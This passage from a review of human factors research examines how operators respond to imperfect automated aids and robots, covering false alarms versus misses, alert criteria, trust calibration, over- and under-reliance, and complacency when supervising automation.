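False alarms affected both responses. In the seconds before any alert or failure, tracking error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, compared with about 130 or less in the other two groups. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, but their poor tracking suggests that they kept checking it.

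In the experiment, false alarms harmed performance more than misses did on the task the aid supported. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures more slowly and less accurately than those with the miss-prone aid, and did worse than students with no aid. Tracking performance did not differ significantly between the two unreliable aids, so the claim that false alarms also do more harm to an operator's other work is less well supported.

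Students whose aid often raised false alarms still acted on 93% of its correct alerts, but they took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. The checks often failed, since these students also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Students whose aid was prone to misses were much better at catching its errors, wrongly accepting only 5% of the misses.

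Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons why false alarms might make people rely less on an aid's silence. Alerts interrupt people, and the false-alarm-prone aid gave 72 of them, compared with 40 from the perfect aid and eight from the miss-prone one. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may reduce trust in the whole aid, including its silence. Finally, students may have watched the gauge during silence to check the next alert more quickly. The researchers doubt this explanation because the students responded slowly, but they might have been even slower without preparing. If the students were preparing, their poor tracking doesn't show that they distrusted the silence.

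Pilots in the 2006 experiments could read the drone's gauges at a glance, which might have made misses easy to catch. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, instead gave pilots an unreliable aid for the harder job of finding military targets from a simulated drone. According to Dixon and colleagues, false alarms disrupted the pilots' other work at least as much as misses did.

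Later evidence suggests that the kind of error matters less when the operator has only one job and most alerts are right. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 students to use an aid to find mines in sonar images of the kind that underwater robots collect. The aid classified 83% of the images correctly at both settings and had a d′ of 2.0. Half of the images contained a mine. For every 100 images, the strict setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the lenient setting produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses.

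Students were right 81% of the time with the strict setting and 82% with the lenient one. Neither their sensitivity nor their trust in the aid differed significantly between settings. Even at the lenient setting, 79% of alerts were correct, compared with 56% for Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid. Students therefore had little reason to start ignoring the alerts.

Neither setting helped the students. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time without the aid, and their sensitivity was significantly lower with the lenient setting than in that unaided block. Meyer and Kuchar's formula predicts about 90% accuracy for an ideal pair of operator and aid with this ability. The lenient setting also made students readier to report a mine if the researchers had not told them the aid's false-alarm rate. Their criterion moved in the same direction as the aid's, although a lenient aid's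 alerts deserve more scepticism.

### A gunner who also operates a robot

In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) simulated the work of a tank gunner who also operates a ground robot. As the tank drove a 15-minute route, 24 students looked for ten enemy soldiers and ten civilians around it, searched for more targets through the robot's camera and answered spoken questions. An aid indicated the direction of enemy soldiers with a vibrating belt and icons on a screen but never pointed out civilians.

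For half of the students, the aid detected all ten soldiers and raised eight false alarms. For the other half, it detected only two soldiers and raised no false alarms. Chen and Terrence counted ten occasions without a soldier, so both aids were 60% reliable. Each student did three versions of the robot task: watching video from a robot that drove itself, also examining still images from its scans and reporting targets on a map, and steering the robot by hand. The table gives the percentage of targets found with the false-alarm-prone aid, then with the miss-prone one:

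| Robot task | Enemy soldiers near the tank | Civilians near the tank | Targets seen through the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | 78 / 61 | 33 / 58 | 91 / 91 |
| Examining scans | 55 / 53 | 44 / 47 | 64 / 74 |
| Steering | 64 / 50 | 32 / 41 | 77 / 64 |

Students did not fully depend on either aid. They found at least half of the enemy soldiers with the miss-prone aid, which pointed out only 20% of them. The false-alarm-prone aid pointed out every enemy soldier, but students using it still missed between a fifth and nearly half.

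Misses seemed to take up more of the students' attention than false alarms when they had to steer the robot. The students found significantly fewer targets through its camera with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one. There was no significant difference on the two easier robot tasks. The experiment gives little support to a general rule that false alarms are more harmful than misses.

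Chen and Terrence thought differences between people might explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Students rated their own attentional control, the ability to focus and switch attention, in a 21-item questionnaire, and the researchers split them into high and low groups. Students with low attentional control found more enemy soldiers, and more targets through the robot, with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one. Those with high attentional control found more targets through the robot with the miss-prone aid. Chen and Terrence concluded that false alarms do more harm to people with high attentional control, and misses to people with low attentional control.

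*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* (Chen, 2009), a later account of the same experiment, narrows that conclusion. It reports that students with high attentional control found about as many enemy soldiers with either aid. They did better with the miss-prone aid only at finding civilians and in the robot task. The evidence about civilians is also weaker than both reports suggest. Both describe the interaction between attentional control and type of aid as significant, but the test statistic they give corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

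A plausible explanation is that people who find it hard to switch between tasks leave more of the work to the aid. When students with low attentional control used the miss-prone aid, they found significantly fewer enemy soldiers while steering the robot than while watching its video. They didn't report trusting the aid more than the other students did, so they may have taken the absence of an alert to mean there was no soldier because they were too busy to check. The study had only about six students for each combination of aid and attentional control, so this explanation is worth testing but isn't a good basis for choosing operators.

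Relying on an aid's silence can lead operators to miss things even when the aid makes no errors. Chen describes a companion experiment in which 20 students did similar work with an aid that pointed out every enemy soldier and raised no false alarms. They found 28% of the civilians with the aid and 45% without it. The aid's silence meant that there were no soldiers nearby, but students who looked away from the gunner's screen during silence missed civilians, whom the aid was not designed to detect.

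### RoboLeader and four ground robots

The kind of error can also matter when a machine recommends actions. RoboLeader is a program that helps one operator manage four ground robots by rerouting them as conditions change. In an early test, it shortened missions by about 13% without significantly changing how many targets operators found (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010, *RoboLeader*).

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, then made RoboLeader's recommendations unreliable. The recommendations were right either 60% or 90% of the time, and prone either to false alarms or to misses. Here, a false alarm is a recommendation to change a route that needs no change, and a miss is a failure to recommend a needed change. The researchers also varied how crowded the scene was by adding or removing friendly soldiers.

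The kind of error, false alarm or miss, affected how well operators detected targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. All these tasks require operators to scan the display, so the result fits the eye-tracking evidence that false alarms and misses draw attention to different places. A designer therefore cannot judge an unreliable route planner by its routes alone, because its errors can also affect the search for targets.

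Chen, Barnes and Kenny report in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that attentional control affected secondary tasks, such as communicating and monitoring gauges, more than target detection and route editing. In the gunner experiment, by contrast, it was linked to performance on the main task. Operators with better spatial ability did better at target detection and route editing, as gunners with better spatial ability had done at finding enemy soldiers.

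### Why a sound criterion can produce mostly false alarms

Designers usually set the criterion low, accepting many false alarms to avoid misses. Knocton and colleagues note that this is common in mine detection because missing a mine is so costly. The rule for the best criterion supports this choice. If correct judgements cost nothing, the rule amounts to raising an alert whenever:

chance of a target > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

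If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the machine should raise an alert whenever the chance of a target is above about 1%. An alert at a place with a 2% chance of holding a person is therefore worth raising, even though 98 out of 100 such alerts will be false. The more serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, the more of these doubtful alerts the machine should raise. If targets are also rare, the doubtful alerts greatly outnumber the clear ones.

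Over the search drone's 1,000 places, these costs give the following results:

| Criterion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| Best if a miss is 100 times as bad | 48 | 2 | 531 | 8% |

The lenient setting finds eight more people but raises 341 more false alarms. Under the stated weighting, eight misses are as bad as 800 false alarms, so the lenient setting is better. But this conclusion depends on the operator treating the last of 579 alerts as carefully as the first.

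### Four false alarms to every miss

Some experimental evidence supports moderately lenient settings. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared two settings of an aid that warned pilots about nearby aircraft. Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. There were two experiments with 12 pilots each, and the aid was about 75% reliable in both. It made equal numbers of false alarms and misses in one experiment and 16 false alarms to four misses in the other.

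The pilots did much better with the 4:1 ratio. Their d′ for detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 at the even ratio, and their average tracking error was 245 instead of 274. Because the alarm missed fewer conflicts, they could presumably spend less time checking the traffic display while it was silent. They sometimes responded about a second later, which may have helped their accuracy because a conflict becomes clearer as the aircraft get closer.

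The improvement in detection seems too large for the change in the aid, whose own d′ rose only from 1.33 to 1.54. Wickens and Colcombe say the pilots' much larger gain remains partly unexplained. Different pilots took part in the two experiments, so some of the gain may reflect differences between the groups.

The 4:1 ratio also does not apply to jobs where targets are rarer. About half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course, and about 70% of the alerts were right. If the search drone were set to make four false alarms for every miss, it would miss 19 of the 50 targets and make about 78 false alarms, so more than 70% of its alerts would still be false. At the setting that is best when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is closer to 300:1, far outside the range Wickens and Colcombe tested. They advise caution about extending their result to systems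 in which fewer than half of the alerts are right.

### Ignored alarms and interrupted work

The many false alarms from a lenient criterion can lead operators to ignore alerts, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The criterion then loses some of the hits it was meant to gain. The lenient drone reports 48 targets and the midway drone 40. If operators follow up every alert from the midway drone but fewer than 83% of the correct alerts from the lenient one, they will find fewer people with the lenient drone.

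Delay can do the same damage if the problem is urgent. Busy pilots in Wickens and colleagues' study took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, more than half of the 30 seconds they had to report a failure. Such a delay matters much less to rescuers reviewing photographs after a flight than to someone supervising a robot as it approaches a road.

An operator who checks every alert still loses time to false ones. If each check takes 15 seconds, the operator spends just under an hour on the midway drone's 230 alerts and about two hours and 25 minutes on the lenient drone's 579. Sound can add to the disruption. At the 4:1 ratio, Wickens and Colcombe's pilots tracked slightly worse with spoken alerts than with visual ones, though the difference was only marginally significant and did not appear at the even ratio, which produced fewer alerts.

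The best criterion for the pair therefore depends on what the operator does when the drone raises no alert. If rescuers look only at the places the drone marks, nobody will catch its misses, so it should raise as many alerts as they can keep up with. If they examine every photograph, they can catch some of the misses, and a stricter setting would save them many false alarms. A team that changes from one way of working to the other should adjust the drone's criterion, even if the software and the hillside stay the same.

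## How operators judge a machine's accuracy and how much weight they give it

The weight an aid deserves depends on its accuracy, so operators have to estimate it. Most have little evidence beyond a figure somebody gave them and the errors they happen to notice. Some also use an aid less than their own fairly good opinion of it would justify.

### Disuse of accurate aids

In experiments from the late 2010s, the psychologists Bartlett and McCarley measured how much people gain from a highly accurate automated aid. Participants made yes-or-no judgements with and without the aid, which gave an answer and an estimate of its certainty each time. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid had a d′ (a measure of sensitivity) of 3, so with a midway criterion it would be right about 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with several models of how a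 person might combine the two judgements, from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. Participants using the aid performed close to the least efficient models, and were much less efficient than pairs of people working together.

To see how much inefficiency can reduce accuracy, suppose an operator who is right 80% of the time works with an aid of this quality, and their errors are independent. If the operator weighs the aid's evidence perfectly, the pair is right 96% of the time. If the operator tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, the pair is right only 87% of the time, which is worse than the aid alone.

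The same pattern appears in face matching, a task that doesn't involve robots. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) describes an experiment in which 160 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone, then 40 more with the answer of a simulated face-recognition system on the screen. The researchers told them, correctly, that the system was right 95% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, but they could have reached 95% by copying every answer. In an earlier experiment with 101 people, a system that was 97.6% accurate raised accuracy from 75.8% to 85.0%, less than half the gain that participants could have made by copying it.

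Participants seem to have expected to score lower than the system would alone. Before judging pairs with its help, they predicted on average that they would get 81.5% right, and 127 of the 160 predicted a score below 95%. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may have known they would overrule correct answers. They may also have doubted the official figure, because their average estimate of the system's accuracy was 88%. Overruling the system was sometimes right, since a few participants got every pair right with its help.

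People can often follow an aid's advice and still benefit from it less than they could. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 126 people steer a ship on a screen and work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. In earlier studies, people without help had identified the hostile ship about half the time. In this study, a strong but imperfect aid highlighted the most likely ship. Participants often took its advice and became faster and more accurate, but their detection was still worse than it could have been. Patton and colleagues note that a person and an aid together usually perform somewhere between the person alone and the aid alone.

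### How often people follow an aid without checking

Schuler and Yang, in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022), pooled experiments in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect aid. They screened more than 10,000 records and found eight with usable figures. Blind compliance means acting on an alert without checking the raw information, and blind reliance means taking no action when the aid is silent, also without checking. On average, people blindly complied with 45% of alerts and blindly relied on 64% of silences. The rates varied widely, from 0% to 98% for alerts and from 24% to 99% for silences.

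If the blind compliance rate is 45%, people may have checked the information before responding to the other 55% of alerts, which is often sensible, rather than rejecting them outright.

People in these experiments did respond to accuracy. When an aid's positive predictive value was ten percentage points higher, blind compliance was about eight points higher. When its negative predictive value was ten points higher, reliance on its silence was about nine points higher. Schuler and Yang compare this to probability matching, in which people follow advice about as often as it is right.

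Probability matching makes an operator less accurate if they have no other evidence. Suppose 80% of alerts are right and both kinds of error are equally serious. Someone who obeys every alert makes the right choice 80% of the time, while someone who obeys a random 80% of them makes the right choice only 68% of the time. The pooled figures can't prove that individuals match probabilities, because the average would be the same if four in five people always obeyed and the fifth never did.

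Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, extended the analysis to checking. People checked more often when the aid was less accurate. Accuracy seemed to affect checking more when the aid was silent than when it raised an alert, though the difference was only marginally significant.

Schuler also ran an experiment with 25 people in each of five conditions. Participants used an aid to look for threats in images while doing a tracking task, and received feedback after each trial. Their responses to alerts adapted to the aid's positive predictive value, and their responses to silence adapted to its negative predictive value. Over time, both moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best.

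In related experiments, participants accepted less accurate threat detection to give the tracking task more attention. Some apparent misuse may therefore be a deliberate trade-off. A busy drone operator who lets a few wrong alerts through might be using limited time well, even though each one would count as an error in a study that scored only the alerts.

### Misuse of inaccurate aids

Some people keep following an aid that is no better than chance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) showed 80 people images made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and asked which colour was more common. Participants answered, saw the aid's answer and then gave a final one. The aid's reliability varied between blocks of trials, from 50% to 100%. When it was low, participants still changed some of their answers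 to match the aid's, which made their final answers less accurate. Nobody told them which answers were right, and the colours were too evenly balanced for them to be sure.

In the best-known case with a physical robot, in 2016, Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 people in an ordinary navigation task, then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot in the emergency, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes before.

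Only 13 people had seen the robot perform badly, and a result of 13 out of 13 is consistent with a true rate as low as about 75%. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger, in which case they were relying on the researchers as much as on the robot.

Other research shows that people do not always forgive a guide robot's errors. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) found that trust fell significantly after a single failure in a navigation task. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that a robot's performance changed people's trust in some studies, while in others people quickly came to overtrust machines.

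Later papers on evacuation robots have qualified the 2016 finding. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) repeats the conclusion that people tend to follow a robot in an emergency whatever mistakes it has made, but adds that many factors remain unexplored. One may be the presence of other people. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that participants in earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Someone alone with a robot has fewer alternatives than someone who can see other people leaving by another door.

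### When each error is likely

Disuse is most likely when an aid is accurate but the operator can examine the evidence and has time to do so, as in face matching. Misuse is more likely when the operator's own evidence is poor, when time is short, or when operators aren't told which answers were wrong. A second task can also encourage misuse, because checking the aid takes effort away from that task.

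Someone who gives every aid a middling weight can make both errors, relying too little on a 95% accurate aid and too much on a 50% accurate one. Holland and colleagues found results that fit this explanation. They measured how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. In each block that the aid's accuracy rose by ten points, this share rose by about two points on average, and when accuracy fell at the same pace, the share fell by about three. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

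Adjustments were much larger in the studies that Schuler and Yang pooled. One likely reason is that following the aid in those studies meant acting without looking at the raw information, so people had no judgement of their own to defend. In Holland and colleagues' task, by contrast, participants had already committed to an answer when they saw the aid's.

### What other people tell the operator

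Operators often start with a stated accuracy, which may be wrong. In one of the experiments that Schuler and Yang pooled, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) told people that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, when its true reliability was 75%. People who had heard 90% lowered their estimates to around the true figure after the first day, but those who had heard 60% continued to underrate the aid over four days. All three groups used the aid in much the same way, so the false figures affected beliefs more than behaviour.

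A manufacturer that understates its robot's accuracy to be safe might therefore leave operators with a lasting poor opinion of the robot. Operators may stop believing an exaggerated figure sooner, but only if they can see the robot's errors. For example, a search team that never learns whom it missed could believe an exaggerated hit rate for years.

Telling operators a machine's true accuracy helps a little. In Schuler's experiments, people who knew how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to find out for themselves. Carragher and colleagues also gave participants the true figure, but the participants still estimated the system's accuracy seven points too low.

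### How much the operator has to see

People tend to judge a robot's reliability before they have seen enough of its work. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. The arm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and its reliability could change once a student felt sure of the starting level. Students pressed a button when they noticed a change and again when they felt they knew the new level. They made these judgements before they had enough evidence to be confident.

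They needed more evidence than most people would guess. In runs of ten objects, a robot that sorts correctly half the time will still get at least seven right in 17% of runs, and a robot that is right 75% of the time will get fewer than seven right in 22%. An observer who uses seven out of ten as the dividing line will confuse the two robots about one time in five. Cutting both error rates to about 5% takes nearly 40 observations, or over two and a half minutes of watching this arm, which took four seconds per object. Telling a 90% robot from a 95% one with the same confidence takes roughly 300 observations.

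Even professionals may need more than a short session to judge how accurate a machine is. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022), 22 drone operators used an aid that identified targets in a US Army flight simulator. The aid was 90% accurate for some operators and 70% for others, but the two groups' trust in it did not differ reliably. With so few operators, the study could have missed a real difference. Trust seemed to follow the aid's accuracy most closely among the most tired operators, but this odd result rests on about four people for each combination of accuracy and fatigue.

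### Errors on easy cases

Operators also judge an aid by which errors it makes. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) showed people short videos simulating footage from a ground robot searching an office building after a terrorist attack. They had to say whether each clip showed a terrorist, a bomb, an unconscious civilian or an empty room, and an aid suggested an answer. Ross had already tested how many people could identify the target in each clip without help, which indicated how obvious an aid's error would be.

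The more obvious the error, the less likely participants were to agree with the aid's next answer, which was always correct. They were also less likely to agree after a false alarm (80%) than after a miss (95%). This fits the idea that false alarms are easier to notice, because someone looking at an empty room can see at once that the terrorist the aid reported isn't there.

An error on an easy case can be good evidence against a human colleague, since a person who misses a terrorist in plain view will probably miss a half-hidden bomb too. It is weaker evidence against a machine, which may have trouble with different cases than a person would. Software that mistakes a sunlit rock for a hiker may still be better than any rescuer at finding a warm body in a thermal image. After an obvious error, Ross's participants were less likely to agree with a teammate they believed to be human than with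 a robot.

With a robot arm, smooth movement can hide an error. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked 326 people to bet on whether a robot would put a plastic bottle in the bin. They could bet $2 on the robot or on a fair coin, and then rated their confidence. The researchers turned each answer into a score from −5, for great confidence in the coin, to +5, for great confidence in the robot. The table shows how the average score changed after participants watched one video:

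| What the robot did | Change after the failure | Change if it then succeeded in the same video |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | – | +1.31 |

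Participants lost no confidence in a robot that threw away somebody's flask, and 42% of those in that condition took the video for a success. However, the evidence that the five failures affected confidence differently is weak. The overall comparison was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests. Each condition had only about 30 people, who watched a video instead of working with the robot.

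If the pattern holds, people will overrate robots that choose the wrong object, the error that accounted for most of the effect of clutter in Guru and colleagues' simulations. An operator who watches for fumbling and freezing could conclude that such a robot is doing well while it puts away the wrong objects in the wrong places.

People whose first video ended in failure quickly regained confidence after watching the robot succeed, and a success straight after a failure had about the same effect as a success with no failure before it. This is reasonable if the robot has recovered from a passing fault, but one success is weak evidence about a robot that fails one time in four.

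### The order of good and bad spells

Three experiments by overlapping groups of researchers tested whether people notice when an aid gets better or worse. All used the blue and orange images and 300 trials. The aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, so the average was the same for everyone and only the order differed.

The earliest of these studies, *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), found that trust fell in both groups, even among people whose aid was improving. Holland and colleagues repeated the design and directly measured how often people switched to the aid's answer. Holland and Neyedli then told participants the right answer after every trial in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025).

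| Study | Right answer shown? | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell in both groups |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Did not change in either group |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Stayed higher in the group whose aid started at 100% |

In the 2025 experiment, the first block of trials seems to have set people's trust, and 250 further trials with feedback did not change it. People whose aid went from perfect to right half the time still trusted it more than the other group trusted an aid that had become perfect.

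The evidence that this first impression lasts is weaker than it looks from the published statistics. Holland and Neyedli compared two groups drawn from 80 people, but their test has 452 degrees of freedom, which roughly reflects how many observations were assumed to be independent. They therefore seem to have counted repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more certain than they are.

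Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability in all three experiments, so they must have kept using it to some extent, however much they said they trusted it. A supervisor who asked them every few minutes how much they trusted the aid would not have learned that it was getting worse.

Trust in a physical robot seems to respond more quickly. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues had people take a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012). The robot could drive itself or share control with the operator, and in some runs the self-driving mode became less reliable partway through. These drops in reliability affected people's trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance.

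Trust was more closely tied to the participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. People who had to intervene a lot may have judged the robot by how much work it made for them. That would help explain why trust changed here but not in the colour experiments, where a wrong answer created no extra work.

A single trust rating at the end of a run hides changes in trust during the run and may give too much weight to the beginning and end, according to *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013). Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues therefore measured trust as people drove the robot. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that drops in reliability early in a run affected trust differently from drops in the middle or near the end. A summary of the wider project on Grantome, a database of research grants, adds that failures affected trust immediately. It also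 reports that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation, perhaps because they saw fewer of its errors.

### A poor aid beside a better one

An operator with several robots might judge each by its own record or let one robot's errors colour the view of the others. Ross tested this with 296 people who watched two videos at once, each with its own aid. One aid could be right 75% of the time and the other 95%, or both could have the same accuracy. Ross did not tell participants how accurate the aids were. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 9, and agreement is the share of clips on which the participant gave the same answer as the aid:

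| | Trust in a 75% aid | Trust in a 95% aid | Agreement with a 75% aid | Agreement with a 95% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside an equally accurate aid | 5.59 | 7.07 | 77% | 85% |
| Beside the other kind | 6.03 | 6.84 | 77% | 83% |

Participants trusted the poor aid slightly more when it worked beside a good one, and they agreed with the good aid slightly less when it worked beside a poor one. Both differences were statistically significant. Trust in the good aid did not fall significantly, and agreement with the poor aid did not change. A team that adds a mediocre robot to a good one might therefore get slightly less value from the good one, but this effect is much smaller than the difference between the aids themselves.

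Ross expected this spillover to be greatest between two identical robots, smaller between two different robots, and smallest between two human teammates, but found little support for this. On average, people trusted and agreed with the three kinds of teammate about equally.

Some of this agreement would have occurred without the aids. In another of Ross's experiments, people who watched one video without an aid were right 82% of the time. If people this accurate ignored the aid, and their errors were independent of the aid's, they would still agree with an aid that was 95% accurate on 13 to 16 percentage points more clips than with one that was 75% accurate. The actual gap was about eight points. Watching two videos is harder than watching one, so participants' unaided accuracy was probably below 82% and the expected gap smaller. Still, these figures are little evidence that participants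 gave the better aid more weight.

### Confidence in one's own skill

Human-factors researchers Lee and Moray proposed that people use a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Carragher and colleagues tested this by subtracting each participant's self-confidence from their trust in the face-recognition system. Participants with higher scores tended to gain more from the system, though the correlation was modest (0.32).

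The 25 participants who thought they were better at matching faces than the system gained much less from it. The typical member of this group achieved 22% of the possible improvement, compared with 60% among those who thought the system was better. Their unaided scores were not significantly different from everyone else's, so their confidence did not appear to reflect greater skill. Across all participants, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, even after they had judged 40 pairs.

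Overconfidence can't explain the disuse in the group as a whole, though. After the unaided pairs, participants thought on average that they had got 64% right, when they had got 82%. They believed the system was 24 points more accurate than they were, but the true gap was 13 points. If they had acted on these beliefs, they would have overruled the system very rarely. They may have felt sure about particular faces despite having a low opinion of their overall ability.

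Other experiments do not show a simple link between confidence and reliance. Among Ross's participants, self-confidence was unrelated to how often they agreed with their aids. In Holland and colleagues' study, self-confidence stayed near 80 out of 100 while the aid's reliability changed by 50 percentage points. Rittenberg and colleagues found that more confident people's trust changed more when the aid's reliability did, so confidence may sometimes go with closer attention to the machine's performance.

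## Supervising robots that act on their own

Someone supervising a delivery robot usually does nothing, because the robot keeps driving unless they intervene. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention therefore relies on the robot as fully as one who has looked and found nothing wrong. By contrast, an operator who uses a search drone's alerts makes a decision about each one, even if only to accept it.

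To prevent harm, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and take control while the robot keeps moving. The latest delivery robot from Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform, has a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour, according to *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026). At that speed, the robot travels about 21 metres if the supervisor takes five seconds to react.

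### Complacency

Complacency is failing to monitor an automated system adequately. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) finds that most definitions share three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result, for example by missing a failure or responding late.

The third condition makes complacency a poor explanation for an accident, because the accident is part of the evidence that the crew was complacent. Some researchers therefore compare how often people do check to how often they should.

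A simple model gives an idea of how often that is. Suppose a failure can happen at any moment and no alarm announces it. Each check takes the operator away from other work for c seconds, the robot fails f times a second on average, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed does as much damage as losing h seconds of work. The total cost is lowest when:

time between checks = √(2c / (f × h))

If a check takes two seconds, the robot fails once an hour and h is 1, the operator should check every two minutes. An average failure will last one minute before anyone sees it. If the robot improves to one failure in 100 hours, the operator should check every 20 minutes, and an average failure will last ten minutes.

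The improved robot's failures are harder to catch, even though nobody has been complacent. It is still much better, because checks and failures together use up 12 seconds of work an hour, down from 120.

Checking a robot at intervals gives little protection when harm comes quickly. If a failing robot can be saved only within ten seconds, an operator who glances at it every two minutes will be in time for about one failure in 12.

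Experiments suggest that people miss more failures when a system is reliable, but mainly when they have other work to do. In one from the early 1990s that Merritt and colleagues describe, operators who also had manual tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. Reliability made no difference to operators who only monitored. In another experiment from the same period, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job manually.

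Merritt and colleagues conclude that complacency is mainly a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Two groups of researchers tried and failed to prevent this by putting the automated task in the middle of the screen. Evidently, an operator can have a robot's camera picture in full view without taking in what it shows.

### When the machine does more of the job

Better automation can also mean that the machine does more of the work, regardless of how reliable it is. Many human-factors researchers expect this to improve results when the machine works properly but worsen them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

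The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom worked on the meta-analysis, summarise and defend it in a 2020 reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more at one of the four stages from gathering information to carrying out an action, or took over a later stage.

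The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely each outcome correlated with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
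| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Only the first result is strong. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that people did worse after more automation. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain. The workload result is weaker than its published p-value of about 0.05 suggests, because the test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. The correlations give only the direction of an effect, so a designer can't use them to estimate how much worse a failure would be.

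In the experiments on breakdowns, the automation stopped completely and people had to do the job themselves. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a supervisor takes over than of whether the supervisor notices a robot quietly doing the wrong thing. Some of the awareness scores come closer to measuring whether supervisors notice, because they counted how often operators missed the automation's mistakes.

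The trade-off looked sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. That would be a good reason to leave the choice of action to a person, but the figure appears to come from only two experiments, and the same three researchers ran both.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some separate support. In one condition of its flight experiment, a computer found and identified targets but the pilot decided when to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation.

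The strongest contrary evidence comes from a test of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope power plant simulator (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, while the software supporting the crews kept working. More help from working software could easily make a crew better at dealing with a stuck valve. They also object that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew what those readings were. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them more out of touch.

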